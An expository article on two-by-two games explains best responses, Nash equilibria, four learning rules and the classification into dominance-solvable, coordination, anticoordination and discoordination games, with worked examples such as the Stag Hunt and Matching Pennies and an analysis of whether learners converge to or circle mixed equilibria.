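# The four classes of two-by-two games and what they predict about learning

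## Best responses, equilibrium and learning in a two-by-two game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The smallest games of any interest are two-by-two games, in which two players, conventionally called Row and Column, each choose one of two strategies without seeing the other's choice. The two choices together determine what each player receives. These games appear in several disciplines, often under different names. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) that the game biologists call Hawk-Dove has the same structure as the one economists call Chicken.

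Classical game theorists looked for equilibria, combinations of strategies from which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. Later researchers have studied whether two players who start elsewhere and adjust from experience end up at an equilibrium, and at which one. In two-by-two games, the answer depends in good part on which of four classes the game belongs to: dominance-solvable, coordination, anticoordination or discoordination.

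### Payoffs and best responses

A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. Each cell of the table gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | a, e | b, g |
| Row plays 2 | c, f | d, h |

The lettering comes from *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, in which Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2022) worked out how a family of learning rules behaves across games of this size. Only the order of Column's letters is awkward. Row compares a with c and b with d, reading down the table, while Column compares e with g and f with h, reading across.

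A pure strategy is a definite choice of 1 or 2. A mixed strategy is a random choice with fixed probabilities. Row plays strategy 1 with probability x and strategy 2 with probability 1 − x, and Column does the same with probabilities y and 1 − y. Each pair (x, y) is a point in the unit square, whose corners are the four pure outcomes.

Against an opponent who chooses at random, a player can only compare averages, or expected payoffs. When Column mixes with probability y, Row's strategies bring

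strategy 1: ay + b(1 − y)

strategy 2: cy + d(1 − y)

and when Row mixes with probability x, Column's strategies bring

strategy 1: ex + f(1 − x)

strategy 2: gx + h(1 − x).

A best response is the strategy that pays a player most against a given strategy, pure or mixed, of the opponent. To find Row's, subtract Row's second line from the first. The advantage of strategy 1 over strategy 2 is

(a − c)y + (b − d)(1 − y).

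This is a straight line in y, so it changes sign at most once as y goes from 0 to 1. Row therefore either has the same best response to everything Column might do or switches best response at a single threshold. Away from the threshold, the best response is pure, because a player is willing to mix only where both strategies have the same expected payoff.

There is no threshold when one strategy strictly dominates the other. Row's strategy 1 strictly dominates strategy 2 if a > c and b > d, and strategy 2 dominates if both inequalities are reversed. Comparing payoffs against Column's two pure strategies is enough, because the difference between Row's payoffs is linear in the probability that Column plays strategy 1, so if it is positive at both ends, it is positive in between. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect, defecting strictly dominates cooperating for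 both players, although they would both do better if they both cooperated.

### Equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Nash (1950) introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. He wrote of one combination of strategies "countering" another, and defined an equilibrium as a combination that counters itself. He proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may mix their strategies. In some two-by-two games, none of the four pure outcomes is an equilibrium.

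Checking a pure outcome takes two comparisons. Outcome (1,1) is an equilibrium if a ≥ c and e ≥ g, so that neither player gains by switching alone, and the other three corners work the same way. A mixed equilibrium needs a calculation, which rests on a condition that Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, derived: in equilibrium a player puts positive probability on a strategy only if no other strategy would pay that player more. If Row plays both strategies with positive probability, then, both must pay the same. Setting Row's two lines equal,

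ay + b(1 − y) = cy + d(1 − y), which gives y* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d).

Setting Column's two lines equal gives

x* = (h − f)/(e − f − g + h).

The pair (x*, y*) is an equilibrium in which both players mix whenever x* and y* both lie strictly between 0 and 1. This condition holds for y* exactly when a − c and d − b have the same sign, and for x* exactly when e − g and h − f have the same sign.

Column's equilibrium probability y* depends only on Row's payoffs, and Row's probability x* only on Column's. In one of Nash's examples, Row and Column receive 1 and 2 at (1,1), −1 and −4 at (1,2), −4 and −1 at (2,1), and 2 and 1 at (2,2). Both matching outcomes are pure equilibria. The formulas add a third equilibrium at x* = 1/4 and y* = 3/8, where each player expects to lose a quarter of a unit, although each would gain at least 1 at either pure equilibrium. If Row's payoff at (1,1) rises from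 1 to 9, Row's equilibrium probability of playing strategy 1 stays at 1/4, while Column's falls from 3/8 to 3/16 to keep Row indifferent. It is hard to believe that people would react to a bigger payoff this way, but the result follows from the definition of equilibrium, because each player's mixture only has to make the other indifferent.

Nash added that players in empirical tests tended towards (1,1). The definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect (1,1) over the other two equilibria, so any reason would have to come from how the players reached it.

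### Four learning rules

A learning rule turns what a player has seen so far into that player's strategy for the next round of the same game. The four rules below need less information than the equilibrium formulas, because Row uses Row's own payoffs and some record of what Column has done, but never Column's payoffs. A player who follows one of these rules does not consider how a choice in this round will affect the opponent in later rounds, and does not use strategies such as Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Pangallo and colleagues make the same restriction and concede that it is less realistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where experimenters have repeatedly found people using such strategies.

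Each formula below is for Row, and Column's is its mirror image. BR(y) stands for Row's best response to y.

Under best-response dynamics, each player plays the best response to the opponent's last move:

x(t+1) = BR(y(t)).

Hofbauer and Sigmund also use the name for a continuous process in large populations, dx/dt = BR(y) − x, in which a small fraction of the players at a time switch to the current best response. Apart from a change of time scale, this process is a continuous version of fictitious play, and it can behave quite differently from the round-by-round rule.

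Under fictitious play, each player best-responds to the average of the opponent's past choices:

x(t+1) = BR(ȳ(t)), where ȳ(t) = [y(1) + … + y(t)]/t.

The mathematician George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 as a way of computing equilibria, and economists only later read it as a model of learning. A new round moves the average by at most 1/(t+1), so a player with a long history changes course slowly. The formula doesn't specify what a player believes before the first round or what a player does when both strategies are best responses. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) adds a prior belief, which counts as a chosen number of extra rounds, and a tie-breaking rule.

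Under exponential weights, each player multiplies the probability of each strategy by the exponential of its payoff times a step size η, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

x(t+1) = x(t)exp(ηu₁) / [x(t)exp(ηu₁) + (1 − x(t))exp(ηu₂)].

Here u₁ and u₂ are the expected payoffs of Row's two strategies against Column's strategy in round t. Computer scientists call this rule multiplicative weights. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) built on similar earlier work on prediction to develop a method for learning to play repeated games. They used it to give a simple proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem, the founding result on games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

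Under replicator dynamics, strategies grow in proportion to their payoff advantage:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(u₁ − u₂).

This equation comes from biology, where x is the share of a population that plays strategy 1 and more successful types leave more offspring. It is also the limit of exponential weights as the step size goes to zero, as *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows for any number of strategies. With two strategies, one round of exponential weights multiplies the odds x/(1 − x) by exp(η(u₁ − u₂)), so the logarithm of the odds rises by η(u₁ − u₂). As the steps become smaller and more frequent, this becomes a continuous rise at the rate u₁ − u₂. Converting back from odds to probabilities produces the factor x(1 − x), which slows play near the edges of the square and keeps a strategy with probability zero at zero.

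Players who follow different learning rules can choose different strategies after the same history. In Nash's game with its original payoffs, Row should play strategy 1 if Column does so with probability above 3/8. Suppose Column has played strategy 1 twice and then strategy 2. Under best-response dynamics, Row responds only to the last move and plays strategy 2. Under fictitious play, Row responds to Column's average play, which is strategy 1 in 2/3 of rounds, and plays strategy 1. Under exponential weights, with an even start and a step size of 0.1, Row's probability of strategy 1 rises to 0.73 after two rounds and falls to 0.67 after the third. Replicator dynamics, run for 0.1 units of time against a Column who stays on strategy 2, produces exactly the same fall. The two rules differ only when Column's strategy also changes during the step, because exponential weights holds it fixed and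 replicator dynamics does not.

In a real game, a player sees the opponent's choice in each round but not the probabilities behind it, so the player's information is noisy. Theorists usually leave this noise out of their models. Pangallo and colleagues do so by assuming that the players meet a very large number of times between updates. In their analysis, the four rules are special or limiting cases of a wider family, experience-weighted attraction.

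### What counts as convergence

Learners can converge to an equilibrium in two senses. Round-by-round convergence, which computer scientists call last-iterate convergence, means that the strategies x(t) and y(t) approach an equilibrium as the rounds go by. Time-average convergence means that the long-run frequencies of play approach an equilibrium, though play itself may keep moving. Round-by-round convergence implies time-average convergence, but not vice versa. Learners may also fail to converge in either sense.

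In Matching Pennies, the frequencies of play can converge to equilibrium even though play itself does not. Each player lays down a coin; Row wins Column's coin if the faces match, and Column wins Row's if they differ. At the only equilibrium, each player chooses Heads with probability 1/2. Suppose Row alternates, starting with Heads. Row's share of Heads runs 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, and after 101 rounds it is 51/101, about 0.505. The share approaches 1/2, but Row's choice in each round remains as far from an even mixture as it can be. If Column notices the pattern, Column can win every round from then on. If Column instead alternates in step with Row, both players' frequencies converge to equilibrium, but Row wins every round, whereas at the equilibrium each would break even on average.

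Time averages therefore leave out a lot, including who is winning. When fictitious play is said to converge to a mixed equilibrium, the claim is about these averages. A player who best-responds to an average plays a pure strategy in every round, ties aside, so the round-by-round play cannot converge to a mixture. The classical theorems are about the averages, and Moon defines the process directly as a sequence of averages.

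In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies approach equilibrium if neither player has regret. A player has no regret if, in the long run, no single fixed strategy would have earned more on average than the player actually did. Exponential weights with suitably shrinking steps guarantees this against any opponent. Suppose both players are within a small amount ε of having no regret, and Row has averaged v per round. Then no fixed strategy earns Row more than v + ε against Column's average strategy, and no fixed strategy of Column's holds Row's average strategy below v − ε. Neither player could gain more than 2ε by switching while the other keeps their average strategy, so the two average strategies are nearly an equilibrium.

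That argument does not cover what the players do in any particular round. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, write that attention has shifted over the last decade from averages to the strategies themselves, prompted by proofs that several variants of multiplicative weights diverge or cycle while their averages converge. Modified rules can make the strategies converge too, though sometimes slowly. Under one of them, optimistic multiplicative weights, the error of the average in zero-sum games shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. The strategies also converge, but *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) cites a proof that they can do so arbitrarily slowly, with no bound that holds for all such games.

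Hofbauer and Sigmund describe versions of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it. Under replicator dynamics, the population in these games drifts out towards the pure strategies and stays near each for longer and longer, and its time averages never settle either.

A last complication arises when a player has a range of equilibrium strategies. Moon constructs a zero-sum game with two strategies for Row and three for Column, in which every x from 1/4 to 3/4 is an equilibrium strategy for Row. Fictitious play is certain to bring Row's average close to such a range. But Moon proves that if a player's equilibrium strategies form such a range and are all fully mixed, an average that starts outside the range cannot converge to any point in it, whatever the tie-breaking rule. A two-by-two game has a continuum of equilibria only if two payoffs that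 a player compares are exactly equal, such as a and c, or f and h. Such ties can even stop fictitious play from converging in a two-by-two game, and the four classes exclude them.

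## How four payoff differences sort the games into four classes

The players' best responses to pure strategies depend only on the signs of four payoff differences: a − c and b − d for Row, and e − g and f − h for Column. If neither of Row's differences is zero, Row has one of four best-response patterns:

- always 1, if a > c and b > d
- always 2, if a < c and b < d
- match, if a > c and b < d, so that Row's best response is the strategy with the same label as Column's
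- mismatch, if a < c and b > d, so that Row's best response is the strategy with the opposite label

Column's patterns are the same, with e − g replacing a − c and f − h replacing b − d. Each player has four patterns, so there are 16 combinations. Where a table entry is a pair of numbers, that pair is the game's only equilibrium.

| | Column always 1 | Column always 2 | Column matches | Column mismatches |
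|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row always 1 | (1,1) | (1,2) | (1,1) | (1,2) |
| Row always 2 | (2,1) | (2,2) | (2,2) | (2,1) |
| Row matches | (1,1) | (2,2) | coordination | discoordination |
| Row mismatches | (2,1) | (1,2) | discoordination | anticoordination |

Twelve of the 16 combinations are dominance-solvable, because at least one player has the same best response to both of the other player's actions. That player uses it in any equilibrium, and the other player has only one best response to it, so the game has a single equilibrium, which is pure.

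If both players want to match each other's action, the game is a coordination game, with pure equilibria at (1,1) and (2,2). If both want to mismatch, it is an anticoordination game, with pure equilibria at (1,2) and (2,1). If one wants to match and the other wants to mismatch, it is a discoordination game and has no pure equilibrium. Suppose Row wants to match. At (1,1) Column would switch, which leads to (1,2). Row would then switch, which leads to (2,2), then Column would move to (2,1) and Row back to (1,1). All three classes have a mixed equilibrium, at the point where both players are indifferent.

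### How common each class is

Suppose the eight payoffs are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each difference is then equally likely to be positive or negative, and the four differences are independent because no payoff appears in more than one of them, so each combination of signs in the table has probability 1/16. Dominance-solvable games make up 75 per cent of random games, discoordination games 12.5 per cent, and coordination and anticoordination games 6.25 per cent each. These shares are the same for any continuous distribution, because only the order of the payoffs matters.

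*Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) contains a general formula for games in which Row has two strategies and Column has n. The probability that repeated deletion of dominated strategies leaves a single outcome is

[1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 1)] / (2ⁿ⁻¹ × n!),

which is 3/4 for n = 2 and already falls to 5/8 if Column has a third strategy. The paper's formulas also divide the 75 per cent. In 25 per cent of random two-by-two games both players have a dominant strategy, and in 50 per cent only one of them does.

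Payoffs in real situations are rarely independent, since rivals tend to gain at each other's expense and partners tend to gain together. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues studied this in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (2017), an early draft of their 2022 paper. They drew random games and varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs in the same outcome. Dominance-solvable games were the most common at every correlation. Positive correlation produced more coordination and anticoordination games, and negative correlation produced more discoordination games.

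The share of games in each class can be worked out by hand at the two extremes, where the players' payoffs are identical or sum to zero. If both players always receive the same payoff, the only random numbers are a, b, c and d. The result is a coordination game if a and d both exceed b and c, which is true of 4 of the 24 possible orderings, or one in six. Anticoordination games have the same share. Discoordination games are impossible because they would require a > c > d > b > a or the reverse. The remaining two thirds are dominance-solvable. In zero-sum games, the same counting gives two thirds dominance-solvable and one third discoordination, with no coordination or anticoordination games.

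### The test with A, B, C and D

The signs of the differences settle the class, but not how strongly each player cares about matching. For that, Pangallo and colleagues combine the eight payoffs into four numbers:

A = (a + d − b − c)/4

B = (a + b − c − d)/4

C = (e + h − f − g)/4

D = (e + f − g − h)/4

A and B contain the same information as Row's two differences, since a − c = 2(A + B) and b − d = 2(B − A). Putting these into the expression for the advantage of Row's strategy 1 over strategy 2, (a − c)y + (b − d)(1 − y), turns it into

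2B + 2A(2y − 1).

The factor 2y − 1 runs from −1, when Column is certain to play strategy 2, to 1, when Column is certain to play strategy 1. So 2B is Row's advantage from playing strategy 1 when Column mixes evenly, and A measures how much that advantage grows as Column plays strategy 1 more often. Row gains from matching Column's strategy if A is positive and from mismatching it if A is negative. C and D do the same for Column.

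If |B| > |A|, the first term outweighs the second whatever Column does, so Row has a dominant strategy. If |A| > |B|, Row matches when A is positive and mismatches when A is negative. This leads to the test that Pangallo and colleagues state as a proposition:

- The game is dominance-solvable if |B| > |A| or |D| > |C|.
- Otherwise it is a coordination game if A and C are both positive.
- Otherwise it is an anticoordination game if A and C are both negative.
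- Otherwise A and C have opposite signs and it is a discoordination game.

The mixed equilibrium is x* = (1 − D/C)/2 and y* = (1 − B/A)/2, so both players mix evenly when B and D are both zero.

### Four example games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, strategy 1 is to cooperate and strategy 2 is to defect. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. In Hawk-Dove, two animals contest a resource. Two hawks fight and injure each other, a dove gives way to a hawk, and two doves share. The rules of Matching Pennies were given earlier.

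| Game | Strategies 1 and 2 | (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,1) | (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate, defect | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | stag, hare | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Hawk-Dove | hawk, dove | −1, −1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Matching Pennies | heads, tails | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The test gives:

| Game | a − c | b − d | A | B | C | D | Class |
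|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −2 | −1 | −1/4 | −3/4 | −1/4 | −3/4 | dominance-solvable |
| Stag Hunt | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 | coordination |
| Hawk-Dove | −1 | 1 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | anticoordination |
| Matching Pennies | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | discoordination |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B is negative and larger in magnitude than A, so both players always defect. In the Stag Hunt, A is larger in magnitude than B, but B is negative and raises the threshold from 1/2 to 3/4, so a hunter should go for the stag only if the other does so with probability above 3/4. In Hawk-Dove and Matching Pennies, B and D are zero, so the thresholds are 1/2.

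Matching and mismatching refer to a player's best responses, not to the outcomes the player likes. In Hawk-Dove, a dove would rather meet another dove than a hawk, since it gets 1 instead of 0. But the best response to a dove is to play hawk, so the equilibrium is dove against hawk rather than dove against dove.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove are symmetric, meaning that the players face the same payoffs with the roles exchanged. In a symmetric game, C = A and D = B. A and C therefore can't have opposite signs, so no discoordination game is symmetric. Matching Pennies, for example, isn't symmetric because Row wants to match and Column doesn't.

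The test has to compare A with B and C with D separately. In the 2017 draft, Pangallo and colleagues used only two products, AC to measure coordination and |BD| to measure dominance. They showed that a game is dominance-solvable if |BD| exceeds |AC|, but the converse is false. For example, if Row has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Column those of Matching Pennies, then AC = 1/4 and BD = 0, which suggests an anticoordination game. But Row always defects and Column's best response is strategy 1, so the game is dominance-solvable and (2,1) is its only equilibrium.

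All four learning rules introduced earlier use a player's payoffs only through the advantage of one strategy over the other, so A, B, C and D contain everything about the game that affects these rules. (A rule that ignores the payoffs of strategies a player did not use can depend on all eight payoffs.) The four numbers do not show whether an equilibrium is good for the players. Suppose we subtract 3 from each player's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma whenever the opponent cooperates. Mutual cooperation then pays 0 each and mutual defection still pays 1 each, so there is no longer a dilemma. But A, B, C and D are unchanged, so learners who start from the same point would behave exactly as before.

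Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, reduce the description further. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change the equilibria either, so only the direction of the point (a − c, b − d) matters for finding them, and likewise for Column. Each direction is an angle on a circle, so two angles are enough to describe any game in which neither player is completely indifferent. The four quadrants of Row's circle correspond to the four best-response patterns. Two angles may not be enough to predict learning, because under exponential weights with a fixed step size, doubling the payoffs has the same effect as doubling the step size, which can change where play ends up.

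### Preference graphs

*Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) surveys a way of drawing games without numbers. The four outcomes are the corners of a square, arranged as in the payoff table. Each side joins two outcomes that differ in one player's choice, and an arrow along it points to the outcome that player prefers. Row's arrows run up or down and Column's run left or right, so the four arrows show the signs of the four payoff differences. A corner that no arrow leaves is a pure equilibrium.

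- Prisoner's Dilemma: two arrows leave (1,1), one for (1,2) and one for (2,1), and from each of those an arrow leads to (2,2).
- Stag Hunt: one arrow leads from (1,2) to (1,1) and another to (2,2), and the same is true of (2,1).
- Hawk-Dove: one arrow leads from (1,1) to (1,2) and another to (2,1), and the same is true of (2,2).
- Matching Pennies: the arrows run in a circle, from (1,1) to (1,2) to (2,2) to (2,1) and back to (1,1).

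The name of the graph is recent. Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The graph structure of two-player games*, called it the response graph, and other authors call it the better-response graph or the game graph. Biggar and Shames later changed the name because "response" suggests what players do over time, but the arrows show only what they prefer. In two-by-two games the arrows also point to best responses, but this is not always true when a player has three or more strategies.

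Biggar and Shames also count four kinds of two-by-two game, but not the same four. They treat two graphs as the same if renaming strategies or exchanging the players turns one into the other, which leaves Matching Pennies, Coordination, Single-dominance and Double-dominance. Their Coordination graph covers both the Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove, because swapping the names of Column's two strategies in Hawk-Dove moves the equilibria to (1,1) and (2,2), so that both players want to match.

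Renaming one player's strategies changes the sign of both A and C, so it can turn a coordination game into an anticoordination game. It can't turn either into a discoordination game, because the sign of AC stays the same. Renaming both players' strategies changes neither A nor C.

Their two dominance graphs separate games that the four classes group together. The Prisoner's Dilemma is Double-dominance. The mixture of Prisoner's Dilemma and Matching Pennies payoffs is Single-dominance. In its graph, three arrows lead from (1,1) through (1,2) and (2,2) to (2,1), and the fourth leads directly from (1,1) to (2,1). Of the 16 combinations, 8 are Single-dominance, 4 Double-dominance, 2 Coordination and 2 Matching Pennies. So none of the four standard examples represents the most common kind of random game.

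Coordination and anticoordination games can be merged into one class when two separate players follow one of the four learning rules, because renaming one player's strategies turns a result about one class into a result about the other. Pangallo and colleagues keep them apart because part of their analysis is about symmetric games, and renaming one player's strategies destroys the symmetry. The difference also matters in a single population, where individuals can't tell whether they are Row or Column.

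Biggar and Shames (2022) also connect the classes by what they call reflection, which reverses one player's preferences. Reversing Column's preferences in the Stag Hunt changes the signs of C and D and produces the circle of arrows in Matching Pennies. Dominance-solvable games stay dominance-solvable, because the test for them uses only absolute values. Reflection also explains the mirror-image shares at the two extremes of correlation, since reversing the signs of one player's payoffs turns a game with identical payoffs into a zero-sum game.

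### Finer lists

Other classifications keep more of the information in the payoffs. In 1966 Rapoport and Guyer ranked each player's four payoffs from 1 to 4 and listed all the games that differ in these ranks. As Marris and colleagues recount, each player has 24 possible rankings, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 games. These come in groups of four that differ only in the names of the strategies, so 144 remain. Swapping the players matches 132 of the 144 into 66 pairs and leaves the 12 symmetric games unchanged, for a total of 66 + 12 = 78.

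Each best-response pattern covers 6 of a player's 24 rankings, so the classes divide these lists as follows:

| | 576 rankings | 144 games | 78 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategy for both players | 144 | 36 | 21 |
| Dominant strategy for one player | 288 | 72 | 36 |
| Coordination or anticoordination | 72 | 18 | 12 |
| Discoordination | 72 | 18 | 9 |

The finer lists distinguish the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only one of the 21 games in the first row where both players would prefer another outcome to the equilibrium. Defecting dominates, so c > a and d > b, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, so a > d. The full ranking for both players is therefore c > a > d > b.

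Robinson and Goforth arranged the 144 games in a 12 × 12 grid, which they compared to the periodic table. They moved from one game to the next by swapping payoffs of adjacent rank. According to *Navigating the Topology of 2x2 Games* (2010), the resulting order agrees with properties such as the number of dominant strategies and equilibria.

Such swaps show how close the Prisoner's Dilemma is to other classes. If the payoff for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 6, it exceeds the 5 for defecting against a cooperator, and a player who did best by always defecting now does best by matching the other player's choice. If this happens for both players, the game becomes a coordination game. If instead the payoff for cooperating against a defector rises from 0 to 2 for both players, it exceeds the 1 for mutual defection, and the game becomes an anticoordination game. If only one player's payoff changes,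 the other still has a dominant strategy and the game remains dominance-solvable.

The ranks include comparisons that are irrelevant to learning because no player ever makes them, such as Row's payoff at (1,1) against Row's payoff at (2,2). They also lack information that learning requires, because they do not determine the mixed equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, raising the value of a shared stag from 4 to 6 leaves every rank unchanged but lowers the threshold from 3/4 to 1/2.

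The lists of 144 and 78 games also exclude any game in which a player gets the same payoff from two outcomes, so they leave out two of the four example games. In the Stag Hunt, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and in Matching Pennies each player has only two different payoffs. In 1986, Fraser and Kilgour included games with ties and counted 726.

These ties do not affect the four classes, because no player compares the equal payoffs. Borm allowed for ties that do matter, such as a = c, when he sorted all two-by-two games by best responses in 1987. He found 15 classes, which Marris and colleagues later derived in another way. Four of the 15 are the graphs without such ties. In the other eleven, at least one player is indifferent between their two actions against some action of the opponent.

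### The names

Coordination and dominance-solvable games have established names. Pangallo and colleagues wrote in the 2017 draft that they had found no standard terms for the other two classes, so they chose "anticoordination" and "discoordination". The published version keeps "anticoordination" but replaces "discoordination" with "cyclic". Marris and colleagues similarly label the Matching Pennies pattern "Cycle".

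Some texts use "discoordination" for Chicken, which is an anticoordination game. This confusion arises easily in discussions that cover only symmetric games, because games like Matching Pennies never come up. Readers can tell which meaning is in use by counting the game's pure equilibria, since Chicken has two and a discoordination game has none.

The 2017 draft has a misprint in the caption to its table of classes, which gives AC > 0 as a condition for discoordination games. The condition should be AC < 0, as the main text makes clear, and the example in the same table has AC = −88. The caption also omits the factor 1/4 from the definitions of A, B, C and D, which makes each of them four times as large as in the text but does not change any game's class.

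## Why learners leave some mixed equilibria and circle others

Two learners will rarely start exactly at a mixed equilibrium, so it matters what they do when they start nearby. In coordination and anticoordination games, they usually drift away until they reach a pure equilibrium. In discoordination games, they circle the mixed equilibrium, and whether they get closer to it depends on how they learn. The sign of the product AC distinguishes the two cases.

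### The equations near a mixed equilibrium

Row's advantage from playing strategy 1 is 2B + 2A(2y − 1). This is zero at y = y*, so it equals 4A(y − y*). In the same way, Column's advantage equals 4C(x − x*). Replicator dynamics for the two players are therefore

dx/dt = 4A · x(1 − x)(y − y*)

dy/dt = 4C · y(1 − y)(x − x*).

Now let p = x − x* and q = y − y* be small deviations from the equilibrium. To linearise the equations is to drop every product of small quantities. The first equation already contains the small factor q, so x(1 − x) can keep its equilibrium value, and the second works the same way:

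dp/dt = 4A · x*(1 − x*) · q

dq/dt = 4C · y*(1 − y*) · p.

The diagonal entries in the matrix of these coefficients, which measure the effects of p and q on themselves, are zero. When Column mixes at y*, Row's two strategies give the same payoff however Row is playing, so Row's deviation neither corrects nor worsens itself directly. It affects only Column's play, and Column's deviation then affects Row's.

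Some solutions change in proportion to e^(λt), and mathematicians call the possible values of λ eigenvalues. For such a solution λp = 4A · x*(1 − x*) · q and λq = 4C · y*(1 − y*) · p. Putting one equation into the other gives

λ² = 16AC · x*(1 − x*) · y*(1 − y*).

Every factor on the right except AC is positive. If AC is positive, λ takes two real values, one positive and one negative, so one combination of the deviations grows and another shrinks. The equilibrium is then a saddle. Paths that start exactly on one line approach the equilibrium, and all other nearby paths eventually move away. If AC is negative, λ is imaginary and the deviations oscillate. The equilibrium is then a centre, and paths around it follow closed loops, getting neither closer nor further away over time.

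In the Stag Hunt, A = C = 1 and x* = y* = 3/4, so λ² = 16 × (3/16)² = 9/16 and λ = ±3/4. Near the equilibrium, any deviation of p + q from 3/2 grows, while the difference p − q shrinks. If both hunters start by choosing stag with probability 0.76, their deviations at first double about every 0.92 units of time, and both end up hunting stag. If both start at 0.74, they end up hunting hare. If one starts at 0.76 and the other at 0.74, they first move back towards the equilibrium, but any remaining deviation in the sum then grows and drives them away.

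In Hawk-Dove, λ = ±1/2, but A and C are negative, so the difference between the two players' deviations from the mixed equilibrium grows and the sum shrinks. One player becomes a hawk and the other a dove.

In Matching Pennies, A = 1, C = −1 and both probabilities are 1/2, so λ² = −1 and λ = ±i. If Row plays Heads slightly too often, Column shifts towards Tails, Row follows, and Column then shifts back towards Heads. Near the equilibrium, a full cycle takes about 2π, or 6.3, units of time.

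A dominance-solvable game has no interior equilibrium for learners to leave or circle. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formulas give x* = y* = −1, which is outside the square of possible strategies. Both players' probabilities of cooperating fall from every starting point inside the square.

### Why the loops close

Linearising is reliable for a saddle because the small terms it leaves out cannot make a positive growth rate, such as 3/4, negative close to the equilibrium. For a centre the growth rate is exactly zero, so those terms could turn the loops into slow inward or outward spirals.

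Under replicator dynamics they do not, and Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, reviews the reason, which is a quantity that never changes along a path. Define

F(x) = −x* ln x − (1 − x*) ln(1 − x)

and define G(y) in the same way with y*. F is smallest at x* and rises without limit towards 0 and 1. Differentiating shows that F changes at the rate 4A(x − x*)(y − y*) and G at the rate 4C(x − x*)(y − y*). The combination C·F(x) − A·G(y) therefore stays constant. If A and C have opposite signs, this is (apart from its overall sign) a sum of F and G with positive weights. Its graph is a bowl whose lowest point is the equilibrium, and a path that must stay at one height in a bowl goes round in a closed loop. If A and C have the same sign, the combination is a difference, and its level curves run off towards the corners.

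For Matching Pennies, the conserved quantity is the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y). If Row starts at 0.9 and Column at 0.5, the product is 0.0225. Play then passes through (0.5, 0.1), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) and returns to (0.9, 0.5), repeating this loop forever. Players who start further from the equilibrium follow a larger loop around it.

Each player's average strategy over a loop is the equilibrium strategy. The logarithm of Row's odds, x/(1 − x), changes at the rate 4A(y − y*) and returns to its old value after a loop, so the average of y over the loop is exactly y*. The same holds for x. F also returns to its old value, so the product (x − x*)(y − y*) averages zero. This makes each player's average payoff over a loop equal to the equilibrium payoff.

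Hofbauer's wider argument covers games of any size. When positions are measured in log odds, Row's rate of change depends only on Column's position, and Column's only on Row's. As a result, a patch of starting points may stretch and bend as it moves, but its area stays the same. A mixed equilibrium that attracted everything nearby would have to shrink the patch to a point. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (Biggar and Shames, 2022) states the general result that replicator dynamics have no attractor in the interior of any game. For two populations, Hofbauer and Sigmund state that a resting point attracts all nearby paths exactly when it is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each player would lose by switching, and only pure equilibria can be strict.

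### One surface for two players

The same result follows from the payoffs without any eigenvalues. Let s be +1 if Row plays strategy 1 and −1 if Row plays strategy 2, and let t do the same for Column. Then

Row's payoff = A·s·t + B·s + terms that depend only on t

Column's payoff = C·s·t + D·t + terms that depend only on s.

In the Stag Hunt, for example, Row's payoff is st − s/2 + t + 5/2. Row has no influence over t, so the last two terms make no difference to what Row should do. Multiplying all of Column's payoffs by a positive number makes no difference to Column's best responses either, and the convenient number is |A/C|. Now define a single function

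V = A·s·t + B·s + (AD/C)·t.

If AC is positive, both players have the same best responses as in a common-payoff game where each receives V. If AC is negative, they have the same best responses as in a zero-sum game where Row receives V and Column receives −V.

| Game | V at (1,1) | V at (1,2) | V at (2,1) | V at (2,2) | Column receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −7/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 | V |
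| Stag Hunt | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 | V |
| Hawk-Dove | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | V |
| Matching Pennies | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −V |

V shows only which way each player wants to move, so it does not measure welfare. It is highest at mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and at two hares in the Stag Hunt, although in both games the players would prefer (1,1).

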